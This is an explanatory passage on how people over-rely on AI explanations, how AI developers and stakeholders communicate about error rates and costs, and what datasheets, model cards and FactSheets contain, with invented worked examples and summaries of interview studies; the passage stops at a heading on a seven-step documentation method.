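People may take any explanation, even a poor one, as a sign of competence. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) cites several experiments in which the mere presence of an explanation increased trust, and one in which it did so regardless of the explanation's quality. This would account for the results on beer reviews and law questions, where explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

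Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw an AI's prediction and then an explanation of it. After the explanation, their confidence rose, but their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%. They knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, so they probably rejected a lot of correct advice. The published statistics imply only about 27 participants, too few to rule out a small benefit.

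Language models now often show their reasoning, and both its content and its tone matter. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, an online fact-checking experiment with 68 people, participants adopted the AI's advice more often when the reasoning was correct. They also adopted it more often when the reasoning sounded certain, and less often when it sounded uncertain. A model can sound certain when it is wrong, so tone is a helpful cue only if it matches accuracy. Delaying the reasoning or showing it only on request had no significant effect, although these designs resemble two of Buçinca and colleagues' forcing methods.

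*Trust Me on This* (2026) reports an experiment on systems that look up documents before answering. Some participants overlooked or dismissed explanations because they felt sure of their own knowledge. Their trust did not always match the quality of the answers.

### Do explanations work when checking is cheap?

Defenders of explanations can reply that these experiments used the wrong kind. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people over-rely when checking takes more effort than it seems worth. In much of the earlier research, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task alone, so people had little reason to do it.

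As an example with invented numbers, suppose a person earns 10 cents for each maze solved, the AI is wrong on one maze in five, and ten seconds of effort feels like a cost of 1 cent. Accepting every answer loses an average of 2 cents per maze. Solving a maze alone takes a minute, which costs 6 cents. If checking the AI's explanation takes 50 seconds, it costs 5 cents, plus an average of 1.2 cents for solving the mazes the AI got wrong, so the person does best to accept everything. If checking takes five seconds, the total falls to 1.7 cents and checking becomes worthwhile. Higher pay also makes accepting everything less attractive. At 50 cents per maze, it loses an average of 10 cents, which is more than the 6 cents it costs to solve each maze alone.

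Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five studies with 731 people and a simulated AI that helped them find the exit of a maze. Explanations reduced over-reliance on harder mazes but not on easy ones, because checking the AI's route saved more work on the harder ones. Over-reliance also fell when explanations were easier to read and when correct answers paid more. So over-reliance is at least partly a choice that depends on the effort and reward involved.

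Effort alone can't explain why explanations made people less accurate on the beer reviews and law questions that the AI got wrong. If effort were the only factor, an explanation that saves no work would make no difference. People seem both to avoid the effort of checking and to treat explanations as a sign that the AI is competent.

Fok and Weld make the stricter claim that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. A route drawn through a maze does this because following the route is much quicker than finding one, and a passage from a trusted source can do the same for a factual question. A list of influential words doesn't help people verify the answer, because it describes how the model reached the answer but not whether it is right.

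Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In 21, it did not, and people using the AI did not outperform both the AI alone and people alone. In five, people could verify the answer, and they outperformed both. In the other three, they outperformed both without being able to verify the answer, but they did just as well with only the AI's answer and confidence score. The pattern is striking, but it rests on five successes, and Fok and Weld themselves decided what counted as verification. The tasks also differed in many other ways.

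Highlights also need to mark the right text to make checking easier. Some participants in the study of benefits questions complained that the coloured sentences usually didn't contain the answer. *HoT* (2025), on a method that highlights the facts a language model uses in its answer, describes a test in which a second AI gave high confidence to 79.2% of highlights in right answers and 73.0% in wrong ones. If right and wrong answers had about the same number of highlights, 48% of the high-confidence highlights were in wrong answers. Low ratings were more informative, since about 70% of the highlights that received them would be in wrong answers. Too many marks can also make checking harder. In Do and colleagues' second experiment, people rated the ease of checking at 4.81 out of 7 for plain text and 3.57 when every term had its own score.

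For many decisions, no explanation can make a model's answer easy to check. Nobody can verify today whether a borrower will repay a loan in five years. Even when an answer can be checked, an explanation may make one answer easy to verify but not its opposite. If a model reports a rib fracture and marks it with an arrow, a radiologist can look there for a break. If it reports no fracture, there is nothing to mark, and she has to search the whole scan herself.

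## Where does communication between AI developers and stakeholders break down?

People who cannot easily check an AI's answers depend on its developers to tell them how often it goes wrong and in what ways. Developers often fail to explain this clearly. Vocabulary is part of the problem, but each side also tends to have only some of the information a decision needs, because developers know how often the model errs while stakeholders know the consequences of an error for them. In larger organisations, people may understand each other well enough and still not cooperate, because they have other priorities or nobody knows whose job it is.

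### Four people at IBM

Piorkowski, Park and colleagues (2021), in *How AI Developers Overcome Communication Challenges in a Multidisciplinary Team*, studied the problem from the developers' side. They interviewed three data scientists and a strategy consultant from an IBM department that builds AI systems for IBM's product teams. The consultant's job was to keep the project moving and the two sides talking. The department hands over every system it builds and maintains none, so the researchers expected its members to have good reason to explain their work.

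The ten interview sessions lasted 45 minutes to an hour. In four of them, one with each participant, participants described a recent project and placed everyone involved on a diagram of the development lifecycle. In the other six, participants brought slides, documents and code repositories they had used to explain their work to others, and discussed how they had made these materials and how well they had worked. The researchers had to exclude one data scientist's material because it was confidential, leaving eight artefacts from three people.

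Two researchers each drew up a list of concepts from the same transcript, then compared and revised their lists over four rounds until they agreed. They divided the other nine transcripts between them. The final list had 27 concepts in nine categories. The categories cover what data scientists told stakeholders, what stakeholders asked for, why data scientists explained certain things and how they presented them, as well as workflow, roles, trust, communication and technology.

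### What a team needs to hold in common

Piorkowski and colleagues used the theory of shared mental models to interpret the interviews. A shared mental model is the understanding that members of a team have in common. As Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, it covers the task's goals, procedures and constraints, as well as the team members' roles and expertise. Team members don't all have to know the same things. For example, a radiologist doesn't need to know how to train a neural network, but the people who train one to detect pneumonia need to know what happens to a patient when it misses a case.

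Piorkowski and colleagues took five principles from earlier work by Scheutz and colleagues on how people achieve shared mental models:

- **Consistency:** team members keep a stable common picture by resolving conflicts that arise from different perceptions, different knowledge or missed updates.
- **Reactivity:** they tell each other about unexpected events and adapt their goals and plans.
- **Proactivity:** they anticipate problems and act early, for example by asking for clarification or offering help.
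- **Coordination:** they set joint goals and plans, assign tasks openly and share information truthfully.
- **Knowledge stability:** they recognise that information goes out of date, and check it more or less often depending on how confident they are that it still holds.

The researchers then dropped coordination from the analysis because the participants said too little about it. They suggest that differences in expertise and language may have made it harder for the two teams to share their goals and plans. They also suggest that teams probably do most of their joint planning early in a project, while the interviews concentrated on evaluation and deployment. This second, simpler explanation seems more likely. One data scientist did describe what seems to be coordination: spending about four months studying the business problem, interviewing sales staff and then holding a three-day workshop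 with another team.

### Expertise, trust and expectations

The participants' difficulties fell into three groups: mismatched expertise, trust between the teams, and stakeholders' expectations.

Some gaps in expertise were easy to close. Stakeholders asked one data scientist questions about the code, such as what a particular line did. After two or three meetings he noticed the questions were repeating, so he put the answers in a document everyone could read. This worked because the questions had short, definite answers.

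Explaining how a business idea had become a calculation was harder. The same data scientist's stakeholders had their own notion of a "near match", and he had to show them how the code combined several elements into a measure of closeness. He did not think they understood how the elements fitted together. Data scientists, in turn, had to ask domain experts about the data throughout the project. Some of this knowledge came through a strategy consultant, who learned about the business from domain experts and then explained it to the data scientists. Piorkowski and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone.

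The trust discussed in these interviews was mostly trust in colleagues. The two teams had not worked together before, and neither fully understood the other's work. The consultant described a period when the data scientists kept changing the model without improving its performance. He had to explain that model building is partly trial and error and that nothing was broken, which he called "a real kind of struggle". The stakeholders' doubts were still reasonable, because outsiders cannot always tell a competent team whose experiments fail from an incompetent one.

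The same uncertainty makes projects hard to plan. Nahar, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, interviewed 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, and 19 of them said it was difficult to estimate how long a machine-learning component would take. Some suggested setting aside a fixed period for research at the start and involving clients in every phase. Clients who have agreed to a research period have less reason to think something is wrong if there are no results partway through.

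Expectations caused trouble because the consultant's stakeholders were used to fixed rules. They would say that one factor should always produce a positive match. If two customer records share a phone number, for example, a simple rule might treat them as the same person, while a statistical model might not, because the names and birth dates differ and families often share a phone. The stakeholders had also made clear that they would not go ahead with a system they could not see into. In one of the organisations that Nahar and colleagues studied, a project manager wanted to promise that a model would have no false positives. A developer can usually get close to that by making the model flag very little, but it will then miss most of what it should find.

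Piorkowski and colleagues also observed that developers had a great deal of influence over stakeholders' decisions, since they were often the only people present who could explain the model. Developers tried to persuade stakeholders as well as inform them. One hoped to get management "excited" about an improved algorithm, and another spoke of having to convince users that the predictions made sense. The study did not measure whether stakeholders' trust then matched what the models could do.

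### Three slides about precision and recall

The strategy consultant in the study spent two to three days preparing three slides to explain precision and recall, two common measures of a model's errors. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the model finds. The stakeholders understood the terms better afterwards, but the explanation "still didn't really resonate with them in terms of business impact".

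An invented example shows what was probably missing. A company has 1,000 pairs of customer records, and in 50 of them both records belong to the same person, which makes them true matches. The company has to choose between two models that flag likely matches. A false alarm costs 5 dollars because a clerk has to review and reject the pair, and a missed match costs 100 dollars.

| | Model A | Model B |
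|---|---|---|
| Pairs flagged | 60 | 100 |
| Right | 40 | 48 |
| False alarms | 20 | 52 |
| Missed matches | 10 | 2 |
| Precision | 67% | 48% |
| Recall | 80% | 96% |
| Cost of false alarms | $100 | $260 |
| Cost of misses | $1,000 | $200 |
| Total cost | $1,100 | $460 |

Model B costs less than half as much as model A, although more than half of its flags are wrong. Choosing by accuracy would also lead to the wrong model, since A is right on 97% of all pairs and B on 94.6%. A model that flagged nothing would be slightly more accurate than B, at 95%, and would cost the company $5,000.

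Managers may be able to choose between the models without knowing exactly what a missed match costs. Model B raises 32 more false alarms than A and misses eight fewer matches, so it is cheaper whenever one miss costs more than four false alarms. Someone who knows the business can probably judge whether it does. A could also be cheaper. If a false alarm led staff to merge two different customers' accounts, it might cost $50 to put right, and the totals would be $2,000 for A and $2,800 for B.

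The developers also need the stakeholders to tell them how common true matches are in everyday use. If only five pairs in 1,000 were true matches and each model's error rates stayed the same, A would cost about $205 and B about $292. So the choice depends on the models' error rates, which the developers can measure, and on the costs and the number of true matches, which the stakeholders are more likely to know. Slides that only define precision and recall don't cover the last two.

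Many teams instead simplify by reporting a single score, often F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 gives both the same weight, whatever the errors cost. In this example it is 0.73 for A and 0.64 for B, so A, the more expensive model, scores higher. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on large language models. One had chosen F1 because it gave stakeholders a single number, and said that showing precision and recall separately "doesn't help people understand". This matches the consultant's experience, but an F1 score doesn't convey business impact either. *Zeno* (2023), a paper on a tool for testing machine-learning models, describes a management team that often made decisions on a high F1 score alone, although its clients needed different trade-offs between precision and recall. In that research,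 14 of the 18 participants found it hard to communicate a model's performance to managers and other stakeholders.

A model can also appear less accurate because it finds things that people missed. For *Exploring Collaboration and Communication Challenges in ML Engineering Teams*, Azamnouri, Haug and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 practitioners at a semiconductor company. One data scientist's model there marked more defects than human inspectors did, and some stakeholders concluded that it was worse. They may have been right if the extra marks were false alarms. But if the inspectors had missed real defects, any test that treated their judgements as correct would count the model's discoveries as errors. Similarly, if 20 of model B's 52 false alarms were matches that people had missed, its precision would be 68% instead of 48%. Developers and stakeholders could settle such a dispute by examining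 a sample of the disputed cases together.

### The stakeholders' side, and larger studies

A study of four people from one department cannot show how common these problems are, and other companies organise their AI teams differently, so Piorkowski and colleagues call their findings formative. They also heard only from the developers. The consultant said that his slides had not resonated, but nobody asked the stakeholders what they had wanted to know.

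For *Are Metrics Enough?*, Suh, Appleby and colleagues (2022) put the same questions to seven data scientists and six subject matter experts at a pharmaceutical company. The experts worked in fields such as drug safety, quality assurance and finance, and used models that predict a number. Both groups cared about similar things, including a model's strengths, weaknesses and unusual cases, but they approached them with different language and experience. The experts felt overwhelmed by the data scientists' presentations and discouraged from asking questions. A developer who hears no questions may wrongly assume that everyone has understood.

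Common technical charts often confused the experts further, so data scientists fell back on error metrics, but these were not enough for the experts to decide whether to use a model. Suh and colleagues recommend annotated charts and concrete use cases instead. One of the IBM data scientists had similarly built his presentation around a case his stakeholders already cared about. When Suh and colleagues demonstrated their approach, experts felt more comfortable asking questions and better able to judge the model's risks. This feedback on a demonstration does not show that the experts would make better decisions.

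The interviews by Nahar and colleagues cover far more organisations and confirm much of the IBM account. Ten participants said they had to teach clients what machine learning can do. Many described confusion over terms such as "performance", which data scientists may use to mean accuracy but many software engineers take to mean response time.

But the most common disputes in these interviews were about training data, and better explanations would not have settled all of them. One team building a model for use inside its own company struggled to get data from the data warehouse staff, who had little reason to spend time on a project whose benefit to the business was hard to measure. Another team received a spreadsheet with only 50 rows to build a model from. Model builders in this position had little bargaining power, unlike the influential developers at IBM. The difference may arise because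 stakeholders need developers to interpret a finished model, whereas developers need data and requirements from other people before they can build one.

Nahar and colleagues found few written agreements about what data one team would supply to another, or about what a model had to achieve beyond accuracy. They suggest model cards and FactSheets as a starting point for documenting both. They interviewed few managers and no clients, so their study leans towards the builders' side.

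At the semiconductor company, the problem participants mentioned most often was unclear roles and duties. The company assembles project teams from different departments, and employees often could not tell who was responsible for what or who had the knowledge they needed. Their shared mental models had gaps about the team as well as the task. One data scientist spent much of his time explaining the same machine learning basics to one person after another. A shared document might have helped, as it did at IBM, but two participants said that people who integrate their software often do not read the existing documentation. Talking directly worked better in at least one case. A process engineer described an integration job that people had expected to take 100 hours. It took about two hours after the departments discussed what each needed and could deliver.

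### What has changed with AI agents

By 2026 many IBM developers were building agents, systems based on language models that choose and carry out a series of steps themselves, using tools such as databases and other software. Lee, He and colleagues, including Piorkowski, interviewed 35 of these developers, all from different product teams, for *The Perils of Agency* (2026). Participants ranked five risks of their own product, then diagrammed the causes and consequences of one risk and the measures they had taken against it.

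The study is about risk, and it recruited people who already had experience dealing with risks. Communication comes up only where participants raised it, so a count such as 15 out of 35 is the number of people who mentioned a topic, and more may have had the problem. The four 2021 participants were asked different questions, so comparing the two groups cannot show whether any problem has become more or less common. The comparison does show that developers of agents have some difficulties that the 2021 participants did not describe.

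The 2021 projects mostly had one AI team and one stakeholder team, whereas an agent may combine components from several technical teams. Fifteen of the 35 developers described having limited control over risks that came from other teams' components or that they considered outside their job. Six described conflicting priorities. One team's agent depended on a tool with a security weakness, but fixing it was "not a priority" for the team that owned the tool, so the agent's developers had to look for a way around it. Unlike the makers of the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver and autopilot, these developers knew about the problem but could not get it fixed.

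Users also need different information about different kinds of system. For a model that matches records, error rates and costs may be enough to choose between two versions. When an agent has changed a file or sent a message, people may want to know why it did so and who is responsible. Sixteen developers were concerned about actions that nobody could explain or trace, and one said that clients in regulated industries needed a record of "each and every step". Thirteen tried to make their agents' behaviour more visible to users, for example by showing the steps an agent had taken or the sources it had used. Others gave users less information, including one developer who called their team's disclaimer about possible mistakes "a crappy solution".

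Perhaps the most important change is that developers may now have no error rates to report. The consultant in 2021 could calculate precision and recall but couldn't make them meaningful. Ten of the developers in 2026 struggled to assess their agents' risks at all, partly because they lacked examples with known right answers. A developer of a legal and compliance agent said there was almost no way to judge an output correct or incorrect. If nobody can judge that, nobody can fill in the rows for false alarms and misses, and knowing the consequences of each error doesn't help much.

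Van der Maden and colleagues found similar trouble among people building other products on language models. In a meeting about evaluation at one company, the designers and product managers were talking about user experience while the AI engineers meant something else. The group settled on measuring "groundedness", or whether the customer's documents supported an answer, partly because product managers could understand it. But they had not agreed on how to act on the scores. When a participant asked what the team would do about a 0.5, the best answer she got was that they would watch for trends. Across the study, 17 of the 19 participants had difficulty turning evaluation results into improvements.

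Expectations remain a problem, and eight of the IBM developers described having to work out with others what agents could realistically do. In 2021, stakeholders wanted fixed rules and the AI team had to talk them out of it. But 15 of the 35 developers in 2026 had themselves restricted their agents to predetermined actions, responses or formats to make them more predictable. One had replaced a fully adaptable agent with a predefined workflow.

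Agents are also starting to read the documents that teams write for each other. Lindley and colleagues argue that people and agents can have access to the same information without sharing an understanding of it. A plan can stay in a repository after the team has changed its mind, and an agent may still act on it. They cite an experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) in which files written to give agents context raised the cost of running the agents without generally improving their success. Lindley and colleagues base their proposals on two studies of teams and their own experience, and have not yet tested them. But the problem they describe is the one that Scheutz and colleagues called knowledge stability, and it applies to human readers too. The IBM data scientist's document of answers would have saved time only while somebody kept it up to date with the code.

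## What do model cards, datasheets and FactSheets contain?

The IBM data scientist who wrote up answers for his stakeholders covered the questions they happened to ask. In 2018, three groups of researchers proposed more systematic documents, in which developers answer a fixed list of questions. Datasheets describe datasets, model cards describe trained models, and FactSheets describe AI services.

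### Datasheets for datasets

Electronics manufacturers publish a datasheet for every component, with its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed doing the same for the data that developers use to train and test models. A bias in the data can spread through a whole system, and developers who download a dataset rarely know how its creators put it together.

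A datasheet's questions come in seven groups, which follow the stages of making a dataset. Motivation covers who created the dataset, why, and who paid, so a buyer can look for conflicts of interest. Composition covers what the dataset contains and which groups of people appear in it, so a developer could learn that a collection of X-rays includes almost no children. Collection process covers how the creators obtained the data and whether the people in it consented, which a hospital's lawyer would want to know. Under preprocessing, cleaning and labelling, an engineer who wants to relabel the scans can check whether the raw files still exist. The remaining groups are uses (including tasks to avoid), distribution (including licences) and maintenance (including whom to tell about an error).

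Gebru and colleagues wrote the datasheet questions for dataset creators as well as users. They want creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. They oppose automating the answers because creators would then no longer have to think about them. Product teams that tried an early version tended to avoid legal and ethical questions grouped in their own section, so the researchers spread these questions across the relevant stages.

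One sample datasheet describes Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 news photographs for research on face recognition. About 77.5% of the subjects are male, 83.5% are White, and only 1.57% are under 20, which is roughly 200 images. A developer planning a system for schools could use these figures to rule out the dataset quickly. But the figures come from a study published in 2014, seven years after the dataset's release. The datasheet's answer on ethical review is "Unknown", which shows that some facts are hard to recover if nobody records them at the time.

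*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations not to admit any training dataset to their registry without a datasheet.

### Model cards

A model card is a one- or two-page document that accompanies a trained model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* because people had discovered systematic errors in commercial models only after the models were in use. For example, Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to look for such failures and publish the results before anyone relied on the model.

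They suggested nine sections. The right-hand column gives questions that readers might bring to a card for the X-ray model:

| Section | Contents | A reader's question |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | Software engineer: is this the version with the known bug? |
| Intended use | Uses and users the developers had in mind, and unsuitable uses | Hospital manager: did they build it for work like ours? |
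| Factors | Groups of people, instruments and environments that may affect performance | Radiologist: does our older scanner matter? |
| Metrics | Measures of error, decision thresholds and the reasons for choosing them | Data scientist: why this threshold? |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, and why and how the developers used them | Independent reviewer: do the test patients resemble ours? |
| Training data | The same details if possible, or at least the mix of groups | Regulator: which patients has the model seen too few of? |
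| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Patient: does it work for people like me? |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps to reduce them | Ethics board: who could get hurt? |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing and further advice | Safety officer: what should we test ourselves? |

Mitchell and colleagues accept that companies may keep some training details secret. They also allow developers to adapt the sections to the model and its readers.

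### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

The quantitative analyses are the most distinctive part of a model card because Mitchell and colleagues ask for disaggregated evaluation, or separate results for each relevant group. Suppose a model is right for 95% of the 900 people in one group and 60% of the 100 people in another. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%, since it is right for 855 + 60 = 915 of the 1,000 people. A hospital that saw only this figure would not know that the model is wrong for 40% of the smaller group.

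Results for one characteristic at a time can also hide a failure, so Mitchell and colleagues ask for intersectional results, which combine two or more characteristics. They cite a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired both women and Black people. But the women it hired, as secretaries, were White, and the Black people it hired, for factory work, were men. The same thing can happen with a model's accuracy, as in this invented test with 250 people in each of the four groups:

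| | Under 50 | 50 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 75% | 95% | 85% |
| Men | 95% | 75% | 85% |
| Everyone | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The model is equally accurate for women and men, and for younger and older people, but it makes five times as many errors for younger women as for younger men.

Each further division leaves fewer people in each group, so the results become less certain. With 60 right answers out of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%. With 6 out of 10, it runs from about 26% to 88%, which is too wide to show whether the model works for that group. Mitchell and colleagues therefore ask developers to include confidence intervals where they can.

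Their first sample card covers a model that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. It gives four error rates, with confidence intervals, for women and men, for younger and older people, and for each combination. Two of these rates can be calculated from precision and recall, the measures that the IBM consultant struggled to explain. The false discovery rate is the share of the model's "smiling" answers that are wrong, or 1 minus precision. The false negative rate is the share of real smiles that the model misses, or 1 minus recall.

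The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for any other group, which means that many of the older men the model labelled as smiling were not. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate than women. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model might not suit a diverse audience and that further training on images of older men might help.

However, a high false discovery rate for a group doesn't prove that the model handles that group's faces worse. If a group smiles less, a larger share of the model's "smiling" answers for that group will be wrong, even if the model is equally good at recognizing smiles in every group. A reader can check for this by looking at the false positive rate, the share of unsmiling faces that the model labels as smiling, which is also on the card.

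The rest of the smile card helps readers judge when these numbers apply. The model is intended for fun applications, such as adding cartoon smiles to photographs, and for helping blind people, but not for detecting emotions. The card also lists a serious gap: the test photographs had no labels for race or skin type, so the developers could not calculate error rates by either.

A second sample card compares two versions of a model that scores how toxic a comment is. Version 1 performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 had much more even results. Anyone who judged one version by the other's card would be badly misled, so developers need to update the card with every release.

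### FactSheets and the supplier's declaration

*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) is modelled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document common in industries such as telecommunications and transport. *Suppliers Declaration*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, defines the term as a supplier's attestation that a product conforms to specified requirements. The supplier usually runs the tests itself, which *conformity assessment approaches*, a guide to US practice, classes as first-party assessment. Assessment by customers is second-party, and assessment by independent bodies is third-party. A US manufacturer can often declare that its own consumer product is safe, but an approved laboratory must test children's products.

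Arnold and colleagues also compare FactSheets to nutrition labels and to Energy Star labels for the energy efficiency of appliances. Businesses that buy AI services often lack the expertise to test them, just as shoppers can't measure the salt in a soup. A nutrition label is useful largely because manufacturers measure the same things in the same units. AI services had no comparable standards in 2018, so suppliers had few specified requirements to declare conformity with. Arnold and colleagues recognised this and argued that suppliers should not choose the metrics and test conditions, because they might pick flattering ones.

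FactSheets document services because a service is what customers use, and it may combine several models. A speech translation service might recognise speech, translate the text and synthesise a voice. If each step were right for 95% of sentences and the errors were independent, the service would be right for only about 86%. Separate cards for the three models would not give the customer this overall accuracy.

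The questions in a FactSheet fall into five groups, which Arnold and colleagues illustrate with an invented service that checks fingerprints for door locks:

- **Statement of purpose** answers a buyer's question about whether the service suits the job. The supplier has tested this one only on call-centre employees.
- **Basic performance** covers how well the service works and who has checked. If the lock accepts at most 1% of wrong fingerprints, it rejects 6.0% of right ones. If it accepts no wrong ones, it rejects 12.4%. With 500 employees arriving each morning, that would mean about 30 or 62 rejections. No third party has tested the service.
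- **Safety** covers unintended harm, including bias, unexplained outputs and changes in the data. The supplier states that the service works less well for children and for people who have done manual labour, and that people it fails have no means of redress.
- **Security** covers attacks, misuse and the storage of users' data, which a security officer would want to know about.
- **Lineage** covers training data and model updates, so that an auditor can reconstruct what happened if the service causes harm.

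The example also shows that a supplier can answer every question and still leave out information a customer needs. The supplier checked for bias by testing its own employees and other office workers in the building, and saw no systematic differences. This test could hardly detect the problem with manual workers, and the FactSheet gives no error rate for them. Suppliers may also answer "Proprietary", as this one does when asked how it monitors the service for falling performance.

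### How the three formats compare

| | Datasheet | Model card | FactSheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A dataset | A trained model | A service, which may combine several models |
| Author | The dataset's creators | The people or organisation releasing the model | The service's supplier |
| Main readers | The creators themselves, and developers choosing data | Developers, buyers, policymakers and people the model affects | Software developers and businesses that buy the service |
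| Moment in the lifecycle | From before data collection through to maintenance | At release, with an update for each new version | During development, with a new version after each change |
| Best suited to showing | Who and what the data leave out | How errors differ between groups | How the finished service performs, and how it could fail or be attacked |

The formats can be combined. A FactSheet can include the datasheets of its training data and FactSheets for components from other suppliers, and a model card can link to a datasheet. The formats differ more in how they are meant to be filled in. Gebru and colleagues want people to answer a datasheet's questions by hand, while Arnold and colleagues hope that software will eventually fill in nearly the whole FactSheet as developers build the service. Software can record facts such as the date of the last training run, but a team is less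 likely to reconsider whose data it collects if it doesn't write the answers itself.

### Later formats

Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) developed Data Cards, a format for documenting datasets, by creating 22 cards with 12 teams at a large technology company. Their template covers 31 themes, each at several levels of detail so that readers can stop when they know enough. For example, a team first states whether its dataset contains sensitive human attributes, then whether it collected each one deliberately, and finally why it included these attributes and how they might affect use. Questions of this last kind were the hardest to answer, but they helped readers assess risks.

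One of these cards shows why a number may need context. Nearly 40% of the perceived-age labels in a dataset of photographs were "unknown", and reviewers couldn't tell whether that was acceptable. They had to ask the team, and learned that high proportions of unknowns were fairly typical for this kind of data.

Other researchers have made cards that software can read. *Application of an ontology for model cards to generate computable artifacts* (Amith, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes software that publishes model cards using an ontology, a formal vocabulary of terms and the relations between them. With enough such cards, a hospital could search for every model tested on children instead of opening each document. *AI Cards* (2024), inspired by the European Union's AI Act, extends the idea to whole AI systems and their risks.

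Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, now have cards too. *BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) shows how a card can distinguish two tests that sound alike. BBQ measures whether a model relies on social stereotypes when it answers questions, while RealToxicityPrompts measures how readily it continues a text with toxic language. A social media company trying to filter abusive output needs RealToxicityPrompts. In interviews, ten benchmark users liked the format, but more than half wanted sample questions and answers and direct comparisons with similar benchmarks. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) offers a questionnaire for documenting evaluation methods more broadly.

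The makers of the largest AI models publish much longer system cards, which *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as a further development of model cards and data cards.

### One template or one for each audience?

The main design dispute is whether developers should all fill in the same template or design their own for particular readers. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two X-ray models. One supplier reports 94% accuracy on adults, and the other reports 90% recall on patients of all ages. The hospital can't tell from these figures which model is better. Mitchell and colleagues hoped standard reporting would make such comparisons possible.

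The best argument for a standard template may be that it makes omissions visible. If every card has a line for results on children, a blank line is a warning, but a supplier that designs its own template can leave the line out. Questions can also disappear without any bad intent. Pushkarna and colleagues found that teams often copied a finished card for a similar dataset instead of starting from the template, and so repeated that card's errors. Teams also deleted questions that seemed irrelevant and reworded others. Each change might have been reasonable for that dataset, but the cards became less consistent, and nobody could recover relevant questions that a team had deleted.

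Piorkowski, Richards and Hind (2022) argue for separate templates in *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency*, on the grounds that no single template can meet the needs of readers as different as data scientists, regulators, end users and the people a system affects. An engineer deploying the X-ray model may need to know how much memory it uses, while a nurse may need to know when to ignore it. A template that covered everything would make these facts hard to find, and a short one would leave them out. Piorkowski and colleagues accept that a universal "AI nutritional label" may suit general transparency goals, but expect it to miss facts specific to a use, a field or a set of regulations. They would instead standardise the process of finding out what readers need, using a seven-step method that Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues (2020) describe in *A Methodology for Creating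 AI FactSheets*.

The two sides differ less than this suggests. Piorkowski and Hind also worked on the original FactSheets proposal, in which they and their colleagues called for standard metrics but doubted that one comprehensive list of questions was feasible. Gebru and colleagues also reject a "one-size-fits-all" approach, though they want every datasheet to cover a few basics, such as who made the dataset and why. Pushkarna and colleagues want cards to be comparable but insist that no single template suits every dataset.

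One way to get much of both is to store a standard set of facts and show different readers different parts of it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI test results, with separate displays for research and policy readers. It also traces each score to the exact test behind it. For example, a score of 0.994 for the language model GPT-5 on the mathematics benchmark MATH is its accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500. Someone who saw only the name and the score could easily take it for a result on the whole benchmark. Similarly, the Model Documentation Form in the EU's Code of Practice marks each item as intended for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or the companies that build products on the model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

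This solves the problem of presentation, but someone still has to decide which facts to collect. A display for nurses can't include results on children if nobody tested the model on children. If both suppliers did, they may have used different scans, so a score of 90% from each wouldn't mean the same thing. Mitchell and colleagues themselves doubted that model cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading results, deliberate or not, and recommended independent audits as well. A hospital choosing between two X-ray models would probably learn more by running both on the same set of its own scans than by comparing two cards with identical headings.

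## How can a team find out what its readers need from documentation?

Developers know many of the facts a document could contain, but they are often poor judges of which ones other people need. Asking readers helps, especially when the team asks about a decision those readers have to make and gives them a draft to correct. People often can't say what is missing from a document until they see one.

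IBM researchers based a method on this idea, and a healthcare organisation that tried it was pleased with the result. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes mainly from one small study by people who helped devise the method.

### Why developers can't simply guess

In *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services*, Hind, Houde and colleagues (2019) studied the people who supply the facts for documentation. They asked nine IBM developers to write FactSheets for their own models. Each developer received a sample with 39 questions and answers, and wrote for people comparing and choosing models in a marketplace. Six of them later filled in a version with ten questions and explained their answers to a researcher. They liked the shorter form but still found it difficult and slow to fill in.

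Much of the writers' difficulty was that they didn't know what their readers would need. They also left out things that seemed too familiar to mention. The developer of a translation model wanted to include its BLEU score, the usual measure in that field, but a buyer from outside the field may never have heard of it.

Hind and colleagues found that most developers couldn't picture the reader of their documentation, with two exceptions. A human resources team updated its models of salaries and staff retention every year for a known set of reviewers. In banks and similar firms, specialist teams wrote about 100 pages per model for regulators whose criteria they knew.

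Developers also forgot what they had done. For one FactSheet, it took several hours over two days to work out how a data scientist had cut a small table from 25 columns to 12, even though the data scientist was still available to answer questions. A team that wants such facts has to find out early who knows them.

### The seven steps

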